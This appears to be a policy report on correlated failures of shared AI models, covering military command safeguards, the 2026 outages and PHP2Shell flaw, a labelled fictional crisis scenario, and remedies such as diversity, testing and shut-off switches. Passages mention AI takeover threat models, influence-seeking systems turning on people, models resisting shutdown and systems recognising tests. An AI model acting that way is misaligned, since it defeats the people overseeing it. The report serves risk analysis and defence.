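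The misalignment threat is the most disputed. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler doubts that rogue AI would use military force to overthrow governments, because seizing power that way is harder than many people in AI safety assume. Steckler still considers poorly controlled military AI a large and present danger, and thinks many of its remedies would also reduce the risk of a takeover. Torges's argument still holds if Steckler is right, because an outsider or a general could exploit the same concentration of control.

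Torges's assumption of perfect obedience is also questionable. Today's language models refuse some requests, so developers might be able to train a military AI to refuse unlawful orders. But if every unit used the same model, the refusals would be correlated. Suppose a general orders 20 units to fire on civilians, and each human commander has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is then less than one in a thousand. If copies of one model command the units instead, and all make the same choice, a 30% chance of refusal leaves a 70% chance that all 20 obey.

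Human commanders are not really independent, since they share their training and fear the same punishments, so the difference between them and copies of one model would be smaller than if they were. Identical refusals could also be an advantage, because a model that reliably recognised unlawful orders would stop every unit from carrying them out, whereas a few human commanders might always obey.

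### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges identifies three kinds of safeguards they use that could apply to military AI.

*Integrity of command* ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. Weapons check a code that proves where an order came from, and engineers protect the systems that carry orders. These measures would hinder a hacker who tried to issue false orders, but not a president or general planning a coup, whose orders would be genuine.

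*Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, so that a single break-in causes a partial disaster instead of a total one. It also means avoiding a weakness that the whole force shares, so separate chains of command do not provide containment if they all rely on the same model.

*Soundness of command* concerns whether an order from the top should be carried out at all. A state can check this by requiring more than one party to agree before its forces act, or by allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

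Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. But soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it, so Torges expects them to resist it. Nuclear practice supports this prediction. The United States requires two people to carry out many tasks involving nuclear weapons, but the president can order their use without anyone else's consent.

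Some of the resistance to models that can refuse orders would also have a military reason. Such a model may refuse a lawful order by mistake, and if every unit runs the same model, they may all refuse in the same battle. An enemy who learned how to make lawful orders look unlawful to the model might make an entire force refuse to fight. Commanders would probably find this harder to accept than hesitation by a few officers, because officers seldom all hesitate at once.

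The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partial evidence of how commanders respond to such limits. The Pentagon replaced the company's model rather than accept restrictions on its use. But those restrictions were set by a supplier, and the Pentagon might respond differently to a system that refused only unlawful orders.

### What human control can achieve

The best-known safeguard against nuclear war by machine is the promise Presidents Biden and Xi made in late 2024 to keep people in charge. It followed five years of unofficial talks organised by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from it, according to a Lawfare podcast. But the promise is not binding, and it covers only the decision to launch. It would not have applied to the Chinese ship, where people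 made every decision.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that supporters of a "human in the loop" presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles, and he correctly judged that the alarm was false.

Petrov could do this because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the computer. He knew the system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles than the computer had reported. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that he had one alarm to consider and time to think. It suggests that an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

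If one model had produced all those alerts, they might contain no more information than a single alert, but they would be much harder to dismiss, as the example of the two systems and the ship showed. Software can also merge radar, satellite and other intelligence into one assessment. That assessment may be more accurate than any single source, but an officer who sees nothing else cannot tell when the radar and the satellites disagree.

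The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that a person who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is not really deciding. A ten-hour shift without breaks would leave 36 seconds for each target. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly concludes that AI that advises commanders can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. It recommends clear human accountability, more reliable systems, stricter standards for buying them, and better training for their users.

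*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to a bare promise that a human will decide. It also argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI separately from a country's nuclear plans. If a country intends to launch its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, its leaders may have only minutes to question an alarm. If its forces could survive an attack and retaliate later, they can wait for evidence that hasn't passed through any AI system.

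AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely by filtering out false tracks or finding signs that an alarm is wrong. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. A War on the Rocks commentary predicts that AI will improve nuclear command and communications, but warns that using it hastily and without backups could greatly increase the risk of unintended escalation.

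Governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them, because people are then less able to hold back. A state that wanted to frighten its rivals might be tempted to weaken its promise of human control, or to let others think it had.

### Fail-safe reviews

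In a fail-safe review, a government checks its own nuclear forces for ways someone might use a weapon by mistake, after a false warning or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that account for AI. It argues that the safety and security rules for managing AI in nuclear systems are missing. In 2025, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as outsiders could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

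The proposal addresses false confirmation better than a promise about launch authority does. Reviewers could trace which models processed each warning before it reached a leader. If two supposedly separate warnings had passed through the same model, the reviewers could recommend keeping one of them free of AI. They could also plant a false report in an exercise, much as researchers plant errors in tests of language models, and see whether anyone rechecks the evidence before forces move.

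The Arms Control Association wants risk assessments to look beyond nuclear command because AI may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. A review limited to missiles, launch crews and warning radars would have missed the chatbot in the ship case, because the analyst was working on a cargo manifest.

Congress ordered a fail-safe review in its defence legislation for 2022, about thirty years after the previous one. Suppliers update AI models so often that a review's findings about a model could be out of date before the government acted on them. Reviewers would therefore have to repeat at least some tests after each major update.

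No country can discover on its own whether it shares a weakness with a rival. An American panel could establish that US analysts rely on a model that mistakes a certain military exercise for an attack, but it could not inspect the systems that Chinese or Russian analysts use. The governments would have to tell each other what they had found, and each would reveal how to deceive its own warning staff, although the rival might be vulnerable to the same trick.

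## What would a failure across all these uses look like?

Nobody has yet seen a flaw in an AI model disrupt businesses, armed forces and public services in the same week. Two events in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of what that might look like, although neither is known to have begun with a faulty AI model. In October, AI helped researchers find a flaw in the software behind most of the world's websites, and operators everywhere had to repair it at once. In November, apparently unrelated outages hit a bank, an airline, several other companies and an intelligence agency within seven days.

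### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe seven failures in a single week.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant failed around the world | A defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
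| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped for more than four hours, the longest nationwide grounding in 25 years | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights left late | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments arrived late, including some from other people sending money to its customers | A software bug |
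| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and Apple Music had interruptions | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages went down | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added its outage did not stem from AI.

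There may still be one indirect connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after urgent repairs to the web software flaw, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since installing a repair is maintenance.

People living through the week had less information. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports a spree of panic buying. News of a real attack came the following week. Unidentified hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information.

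How surprising seven such outages in a week are depends on how often they normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of one a week, a week with seven or more comes about once every 230 years. If the average is two a week, it comes about once every four years. Journalists may also have reported small failures, such as Marriott's, that they would have ignored in a quieter week.

In *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, the software developer Breck-McKye (2026) thinks the recent failures are not due to chance alone. They had no known immediate cause in common, but Breck-McKye argues that they look alike because companies now build on long chains of other people's code that nobody fully understands. This could explain why outages are becoming more common, but not why they would happen in the same week. A shared deadline could explain the timing, because when AI tools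 find a serious flaw, thousands of organisations change their systems within days of each other, and some of the changes go wrong. On 17 November, the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged organisations to repair another such flaw in the programming language Java.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a free programming language, maintained by volunteers, that builds web pages when visitors request them. It runs about 75% of the websites whose programming language is identifiable, according to a count quoted in AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). On 1 August 2026, the security company Calif found serious flaws in PHP with the help of a language model. Another company, Wiz, also found them, using its own AI tool and models from Google and OpenAI. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in the code for more than a decade and could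 let an attacker take control of a website's server without a password.

The companies spent nearly twelve weeks preparing repairs in secret with PHP's developers and OpenAI. They could not publish the repairs gradually, because attackers can easily use AI to work out the flaw from a repair. When the developers released the repairs on 21 October, operators all over the world had to act within hours. *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the FBI told them to take their websites offline if they could not install the repairs immediately. Finnish government websites were partly unavailable. Much of the disruption that day was deliberate, as when the Dutch cybersecurity agency took its own site down and the operator of Wikipedia switched off some of its systems.

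Someone had apparently learned of the flaws before then. On 17 October, Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on a decoy server, though it could not tell whether the method would have worked on a real website. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. Attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and a network linked to the US government.

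Well-run organisations recovered quickly. Many government sites were working normally the next day, and the British government said that no large, critical public services were affected, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). Sites hosted on WordPress.com's own servers were safe. But in one survey of 2.6 million servers, about 1.5 million reported a version of PHP that had no fix.

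PHP2Shell is a good precedent for a shared weakness with a shared trigger, in this case the day of publication. The AI tools worked as intended, though, so it is not a precedent for AI systems failing. Similar cases may soon follow, since OpenAI expects such discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months".

### A scenario

The following illustrative scenario is entirely invented. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends tracing a risk from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. Here the hazard is a flaw in a base model, and the event is an international crisis that exposes it.

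Two nuclear-armed states are close to war over a blockaded strait. A popular base model, M, handles documents for thousands of companies and public services. It also summarises intelligence for one of the two armed forces, and many criminals use it. When many documents repeat a claim and a later notice withdraws it, M's summaries include the claim and leave out the withdrawal. This seldom matters in ordinary weeks, so nobody has noticed the flaw. In a crisis, false reports appear every hour and officials constantly correct them.

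### The first hours

On the first morning, a news site reports that the government has frozen all payments to a dozen countries. The finance ministry denies it within half an hour. Banks' AI agents keep holding back legitimate payments because M's summaries leave out the denial. Shipping companies' agents cancel deliveries they don't expect to be paid for. Hospitals' purchasing agents order twice the usual amount of insulin in case supplies stop, which creates a real shortage. The automatic checks raise no alarm because all of these systems are still running.

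Parts of this scenario have happened before. A bug at one bank delayed other people's payments in November, and shoppers panic-bought. But no model flaw is known to have misled thousands of companies on the same morning. Many companies would escape because they use a different model or their agents check the ministry's website directly. At the others, a suspicious clerk could check with one call to the ministry and then release the payments, if the company still employs someone to do this.

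That afternoon, M's summary for military analysts includes a report that the rival has moved missile launchers out of their shelters. The agency that sent the report has already withdrawn it after recognising that the photograph was two years old. A second agency also uses M and gets the same summary, so it appears to confirm the report. An officer who opened the original file would see the withdrawal at once. In the Chinese ship case, one chatbot error led to military action, but two agencies repeating the same error is an extrapolation.

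### The first days

The drones carry their own vision programs, so M's flaw does not affect them directly. But on the second day, officers send several to look for the launchers. The rival detects drones approaching its missile bases and actually moves its launchers out. Accurate reports now describe the same danger as the false one. The ship case is a precedent for the flights, but the rival's response is extrapolation. Either government could interrupt the sequence by calling the other, or by keeping its drones away from the border until someone had rechecked the evidence.

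By the third day, criminals have noticed that M's summaries leave out denials. They falsely announce that a large parts manufacturer has changed its bank account. The manufacturer denies it, but its customers' payment agents keep sending money to the criminals. Other criminals call businesses and pretend to be M's support staff, much as scammers pretended to be CrowdStrike support staff after the 2024 outage.

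It is a guess that attackers would discover a flaw in a model's summaries within three days, although they did move that fast with PHP2Shell. The flaw would also hamper criminals who use M, because their tools would act on withdrawn notices. Companies could prevent most of the payment fraud by calling a phone number they already had to confirm any change of account.

That evening, M's supplier finds the fault and has to decide whether to switch the model off. Doing so would stop the wrong answers but leave every customer without the service. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the authority and technical means to stop a system but hesitate because it has no other way to do the work. Switching the model off also would not undo what people and other systems have already done with its output.

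The supplier takes M out of service for two days to test a correction. The military copies run on a classified network and stay in use until someone corrects them separately. A temporary remedy, such as instructing M to look for withdrawals before summarising anything, might take only hours.

### The following weeks

In the most likely outcome, the two governments talk, the launchers go back into their shelters and the supplier releases a corrected model. Companies spend weeks sorting out duplicate orders, late payments and disputes over who bears the losses. Some private copies of M keep the flaw, just as many web servers still run unsupported versions of PHP. Most of this resembles the aftermath of past outages, but it affects more industries at once.

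For the crisis to get much worse, someone would have to open fire while each side believes the other is preparing to attack. Correcting M would then no longer end the crisis, because both governments would be responding to real deaths. Fighting could also prolong the civilian failures. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a feedback loop in which failed communications delay repair crews, and the delay keeps communications down. No AI error is known to have started a war, and either government could still stop at this point.

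### Why it matters that the failures coincide

The same number of failures can do much more harm in one week than over a year, partly because organisations share the people who do the repairs. Suppose 200 companies rely on ten repair teams, and each repair takes a team two days. If the failures are spread over a year, hardly any company has to wait, and each is out of service for about two days. If all 200 fail on the same morning, the last company recovers after 40 days and the average company after 21, so the total time out of service is about ten times as long.

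A company's fallback may also run on M, and the provider of a different model may not have capacity for new customers. If M normally handled 40% of all requests to AI models and then failed, its competitors would have to handle two-thirds more requests than usual to replace it. They might have to turn some customers away, including hospitals.

Information is also poor everywhere at once. In the scenario, banks, newspapers and government departments get the same wrong summary, so they cannot correct each other. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to use them where they would help most. For example, a repair company might have enough engineers but no reliable list of which hospitals need them first.

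It is also harder to tell an accident from an attack when many services fail together. Suppose that officials see a 10% chance of a major cyberattack in a particular week of the crisis, and that such an attack would disable several important services at once 90% of the time. If accidents do the same in only 1% of weeks, then when several services fail together, the chance that an attack is under way is 91%. If many services share a model and accidents disable several of them at once in 10% of weeks, the chance is only 50%. Officials who did not know about the shared model would still put it at 91% and might retaliate for an accident.

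In November, officials could say within days that they had found no sign of an attack. They may not have that long in a military crisis, and an enemy that had attacked would probably deny it. A real attack could also begin while defenders were busy with an accidental failure.

### From disruption to extinction

Each step from outages to the end of humanity needs its own evidence, but people who warn about joint failure sometimes move quickly from one to the other. The table lists five outcomes and what would have to happen for each to occur.

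| Outcome | What it requires | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | A shared fault that people can find and repair within days | The outages of November 2026 |
| Large economic loss | Weeks without services that have no good substitute, or damage that spreads through banks and supply chains | The covid-19 pandemic |
| War | Leaders who act on a false warning before anyone corrects it, and a rival that fights back | Several false alarms that did not lead to war |
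| Permanent loss of human control | AI systems that gain power and keep it despite every later attempt to take it back | None |
| Extinction | A cause of death that reaches everyone, including people who hardly depend on technology | None |

These outcomes do not have to happen in this order. A false warning could start a war without any economic loss beforehand. People could also lose control gradually, without a disaster, by handing over decisions until they no longer had the knowledge or the institutions to take them back.

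The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so a failure that stopped a tenth of it for a month would cost about $1 trillion, though companies would probably make up some of the lost work later. Such a failure would have to last far longer or spread far wider than the November outages did.

A trillion dollars of damage would still be very far from a permanent loss of human control. The COVID-19 pandemic cost many trillions of dollars without causing one. Everyone would know that something had gone badly wrong, so companies would withdraw products, and governments could pass laws or ban some uses of AI, much as several countries cut back nuclear power after serious accidents. AI systems that had seized power would have to keep it against people who were now looking for them and who might have other AI systems on their side.

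But a disaster does not guarantee a good response. Companies might correct the behaviour people noticed without fixing its cause. Countries might keep using dangerous systems for fear of falling behind their rivals.

The flaw in M could not by itself lead to a permanent loss of control, because M has no aim that would make it keep power after the crisis. A permanent loss would require something like Christiano's influence-seeking systems, or a group of people who used AI to seize power.

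Extinction requires even more. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live in many places and depend on technology to different degrees. They also distinguish extinction from a collapse in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. A long failure to recover would not prove that recovery was impossible. In the scenario, nuclear war is the only apparent way to reach either outcome, and even that would probably leave survivors.

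Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference between a catastrophe and a permanent loss in a formula:

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The formula's last term covers gradual loss of control. If P(C) is 10% and Q is 99%, catastrophes add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of E. These figures are illustrative, since Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

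The formula also shows that preventing ordinary disasters may not reduce the risk of the worst outcomes. Suppose that safeguards cut P(C) from 10% to 1%, but only by preventing catastrophes from which people would have recovered. The risk of a permanent outcome stays at 0.1%, and Q falls from 99% to 90% because permanent catastrophes are now a larger share of those that remain.

### The sceptics' case

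Sceptics can argue that even the less extreme parts of the scenario are unlikely.

- Deployments of one model differ in their versions, instructions, filters and sources of information, so a flaw that misleads one may not affect another. Most websites run PHP, but WordPress.com's hosted customers were safe from PHP2Shell.
- The most critical systems are isolated. Many nuclear communications use dedicated equipment, and Britain's large public services came through PHP2Shell.
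- People adapt. They telephone each other, switch systems off and go back to paper. Over the longer term, industries such as aviation and medicine have developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards.
- Past outages ended quickly. The US grounding lasted a little over four hours, and Breck-McKye puts the Microsoft outage at two days. Even the CrowdStrike crash was mostly over within a week.

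The argument that deployments use different versions weakens the scenario most. If only a tenth of the 200 companies in the repair example fail, the ten teams can restore all 20 within four days, and those companies are out of service for an average of three days instead of 21. Differences between deployments can therefore remove most of the extra harm even if they don't prevent every shared failure. But they help less against a flaw that comes from the base model's training, which different instructions may not correct. Nobody has measured how many deployments such a flaw would typically affect.

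Isolating a network protects the equipment on it better than it protects the judgement of the people who use it. In the scenario, M cannot launch a missile and the drones' vision programs keep working. The danger comes from officers who believe a false summary, which a separate network does not prevent. Isolated networks also need repairs, and a repair can cause a failure. If Clayton is right about the NSA, a classified network failed because staff had to install the fix for a flaw best known for exposing public websites.

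Adaptation worked well in October partly because the people who found the PHP flaws had nearly twelve weeks to prepare, but M's supplier has no such warning. The safest response in the autumn was often to stop operating, since a website can go offline and an aircraft can stay on the ground. But a hospital cannot close for two days without harming patients, and a state that switched off its missile warning system during a crisis might frighten its own leaders and tempt its rival to attack. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that institutions have often learned to manage new hazards, but argue that this does not show whether they will learn quickly enough.

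Past outages were short, which is good evidence against large economic losses and even better evidence against anything permanent. It is limited evidence about a failure across many industries at once, because the people who repaired those outages had help from organisations that were still working. It is also a poor guide to the risk of war, because in the scenario the launchers have left their shelters before M's supplier knows that anything is wrong.

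## What would make a joint failure less likely or less harmful?

In the fictional crisis over the strait, calling a ministry or checking the original file would have prevented much of the harm. Companies and governments can prepare people to make such checks, and can also make joint failures rarer. The table compares the main remedies by the route a failure takes.

| Remedy | Common cause | Cascade | Coordinated failure | Main cost |
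|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping dependence | Finds shared suppliers, but few shared mistakes | Finds links between systems | Little help | Staff time; exposing suppliers' secrets |
| Using different models | Helps if they make different mistakes | Little help if one system trusts another's output | Helps if a joint action needs most systems, harms if it needs few | Giving up the best model; more ways in for attackers |
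| Testing many systems together | Finds shared mistakes | Finds errors that spread | Helps unless the systems recognise the test | Access to many companies' systems |
| Staged updates | Limit the reach of a faulty update | Little help | Little help | Slower security repairs |
| Fallbacks without AI | Reduce the harm | Can stop an error where a person takes over | Make a collapse easier to survive | Spare staff and practice |
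| Emergency shut-off | Stops wrong answers, but also the service | Can interrupt the spread | Helps if it comes early enough | Mistaken or malicious shutdowns |
| Insurance | Pays for limited losses | Pays for limited losses | Little help | Premiums; gaps in cover |

### Finding hidden dependence

An organisation cannot prepare to lose a model it does not know it uses. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, on 23 November 2026. Cueto (2026) summarises its distinction between concentration and correlation in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. The report uses "correlation" to mean that separate systems err in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even if they share no supplier. This is narrower than the statistical meaning, since a shared supplier also makes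 failures correlate.

A company can find concentration by asking its vendors which models and cloud services their products and suppliers depend on. Correlation is much harder to find this way. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), it may become visible only when similar complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study did not measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost. The study is therefore better evidence of what worries a large insurer than of how big the risk is.

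Even a complete map of one company's suppliers would not show how many other companies depend on them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for insurers to count what share of AI agents rely on the same models, clouds, tools and data sources, and how much traffic passes between agents. It found that nobody was tracking these figures systematically. A map of shared dependencies should also include hardware. Swiss Re (2026) reports that about 88% of Taiwan's chip factories are in zones of extreme or very extreme earthquake risk. A large earthquake there would delay new chips, though models already running elsewhere would keep working.

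Suppliers may refuse to disclose what their products contain, and any map of which products use which models goes out of date when suppliers change models. A complete map would also show attackers what to attack first.

### What makes two models different

Switching to another supplier may do little to reduce error correlation, as the studies of shared mistakes suggest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* helps to explain why. It lists six things that two AI systems can share:

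- training data
- ancestry, such as a common base model or a common teacher in distillation
- the developer's training methods
- the surrounding tools and instructions
- the method of checking an answer
- the standard that the answer has to meet

Using a model from a new supplier changes the training methods and some of the model's ancestry, but the training data usually still overlaps because suppliers use much of the same public text. The paper cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

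Changing the method of checking can achieve more. Software that applies fixed rules does not share a language model's blind spots, at least for the faults the rules cover. In the strait scenario, a simple program could have checked whether the source of each report had issued a later notice. It would have caught the missing withdrawals whichever model had written the summary. But such a program catches only the kinds of fault someone anticipated.

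Developers can also try to make models differ by training them separately on the same data. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for *replicable* training methods, which nearly always produce the same model from different samples of data if the random choices made during training stay the same. Such a method's mistakes depend mostly on those random choices, so models trained with different ones make nearly independent mistakes. If each of three models has a 10% chance of misjudging a certain person, the chance that all three do can fall to almost 0.1%.

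They also proved a limit, which applies when the data leave someone out. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and that a developer trains several models on 1,000 random applicants. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is about 37%, and in that case every model may reject its members. With t times as much data, the chance is:

(1 − p)^(tn)

Here p is the group's share of applicants and n is the original number of applicants in the data. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9.2 times as much. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of growth. The growth is slow, which is encouraging for a bank that can collect more records, but less so for developers of language models, who already use much of the available public text. The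 proofs cover models that sort cases into two classes, so they may not apply to chatbots.

Diversity has drawbacks even when it makes joint failure less likely. If a company gives five suppliers access to the same customer records, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of a break-in, the chance that at least one exposes the records is nearly 10%. Users also lose some accuracy. If the best model misreads 20 of every 1,000 scans and the second-best misreads 30, a hospital that divides its scans equally between them will get 25 per 1,000 wrong instead of 20.

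A hospital may do better to use the best model for most of the work and have a dissimilar system check only the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. The second system then needs access to far fewer records, and the hospital keeps most of the first model's accuracy.

### Layers of safety that fail together

AI developers rely on a kind of diversity too. No known technique reliably keeps a model aligned, so they combine several and hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. As with the AI checkers described earlier, ten techniques that always fail in the same conditions protect no better than one.

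Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques with seven general conditions in which a technique might fail. The techniques included training a model on human ratings, having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept a "safety tax", which is what they give up to make a system safe, often some performance. A company that feared losing to a competitor might drop several techniques with a high safety tax at once, however different they were technically. Another condition is a sudden jump in ability, which could make a model too capable for several techniques to work.

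They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions but also differ in notable ways. The analysis is theoretical and does not count actual failures, so it cannot supply a value of β for misalignment. It does suggest that a developer who multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards would be overconfident.

Correlation between failures also affects which techniques deserve research. Suppose a developer's current technique fails 10% of the time. A second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does too, so both fail together 5% of the time. A third fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, so those two fail together only 2% of the time. The third is therefore the more useful addition, even though it is the least reliable of the three.

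Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. In the threshold model of coordinated failure, having ten developers offered little protection when they all used the same flawed training method. A developer that used a different method would make joint action harder, even if its own models were no safer than the rest.

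### Testing many systems together

Most safety tests examine one model at a time, so they cannot show whether models fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise among many agents.

A regulator could give the same difficult cases to all the systems that banks use and count how many they all get wrong. When one system checks another, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses its test for shared blind spots as a ratio. A checker that misses 30% of the other system's flaws but only 10% of flaws from an independent source scores 3. A score of 1 means the two systems fail independently. The score can fall below 1 because two systems that use deliberately different methods can each be strong where the other is weak.

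Testing for cascades requires connected systems. In *chaos testing*, which large internet companies developed for their own networks, engineers deliberately break one part and check whether the rest keeps working. For AI, they might make one agent send false figures and see how many others act on them. This gives an estimate of R, the average number of further failures each failure causes.

These tests are difficult to carry out because the most important links are between companies, and few companies will let outsiders send false figures to their systems. A badly isolated test can also do harm, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. A compulsory test might make models more alike, since every developer would train its models to pass it. Regulators could reduce this effect by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them often.

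### Staged updates and urgent repairs

In a staged update, a supplier changes a few deployments first and continues only if they work properly. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of its customers' machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Catching faults that produce wrong answers requires a larger first stage. The error rate of the note-taking assistant described earlier doubled from 1% to 2%. If ten clinics with 50 notes a week each tried the update first, they would expect ten errors in a week instead of five, and the difference could easily be chance. A hundred clinics would expect about 100 errors instead of 50, which would be hard to miss. The first stage should also be spread out so that it doesn't include all the hospitals in one region.

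Releasing updates in stages conflicts with the need to repair security flaws quickly. Suppose 1,000 deployments need a repair that has a 1% chance of disabling all of them, and a week's trial would reveal whether it does. Suppose also that each unrepaired deployment has a 1% chance per day of a break-in.

| Choice | Average number of deployments harmed | Average harm if harm is the square of that number |
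|---|---|---|
| Repair all at once | 10 | 10,000 |
| Wait a week | 68 | About 4,700 |

Repairing every deployment at once harms far fewer of them on average, but waiting is better if simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm. Waiting loses this advantage if a worm can exploit the flaw, because the break-ins would then also happen at the same time. A supplier therefore needs some idea of how an attack would spread before it can choose.

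Suppliers can avoid part of the conflict by using a narrow filter to block a known attack for everyone within hours, while introducing broader changes to the model's behaviour slowly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that frequent updates also offer protection, because a hidden flaw has less time to do damage when companies rebuild much of their software every few months. Slowing every update would lose some of that benefit.

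### Fallbacks that work without AI

The Zurich and St. Gallen report recommends that organisations test whether they can overrule an AI system, switch to an alternative and keep critical work going during a disruption. Testing matters because a planned fallback may not work in practice. If AI allows ten people to do the work of 100, those ten can do only a tenth of it without AI, so they need to know in advance which tasks cannot wait and how to do them by hand.

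People are also a weaker check than they seem if they see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that their judgment is then no longer independent of the AI's. The paper also cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think it secure. In *The Flattening*, an essay written for a student risk prize, Hatmi (2026) argues that such deference makes employees' mistakes coincide. Hatmi adds that hiring by AI may fill a company with people who think alike, leaving fewer who might notice an error.

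One remedy is to have staff judge a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. This maintains their skills and measures how often the AI is wrong, but it adds to the workload. If judging a case by hand takes ten times as long as approving the AI's answer, doing 5% of cases by hand increases total working time by 45%, and doing 1% increases it by 9%.

Paying to maintain manual skills makes little sense for some tasks, because people are slower or worse at them than AI. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Few companies would pay people to do that work by hand. The case for manual skills is strongest where a few days' interruption would do lasting harm, as in dispensing medicines or sending out ambulances.

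Fallbacks help against all three routes because they work even if nobody knows why the AI failed. In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems turn on people once society could no longer recover from their failure. Fallbacks also weaken that incentive, because society reaches that point later or not at all if hospitals and power companies can run without AI.

### Emergency shut-off

A shut-off power lets someone stop AI systems before their operators agree on what is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives only people the last-resort power to halt systems, because a fault or an attacker may have compromised every automatic check. Some lawmakers want to write such powers into law, and a US House bill of July 2026 deals with emergency shut-off. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already shown that the US government could get a model withdrawn within hours.

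The main objection is that a switch that can stop everything is itself a common cause of failure. Officials might use it after a false alarm, and an enemy might seize control of it. Suppose that a real emergency occurs once every 50 years, and that an error or an attack triggers the switch once every ten years. Five out of six shutdowns would then be needless. The switch would still be worth having if stopping a real emergency prevented more than five times the harm that a needless shutdown causes. That is plausible if the switch stops only a small set of dangerous agents, but much less so if it stops every model that hospitals use.

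A narrower switch would make mistakes less harmful. For example, an authority could block agents from making payments but let them keep answering questions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes *circuit breakers* that slow down or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges pause trading. It also proposes firewalls to stop malicious instructions from passing between companies. But the Flash Crash showed that a pause in one place can make things worse in another, so the authority would have to test the breakers together.

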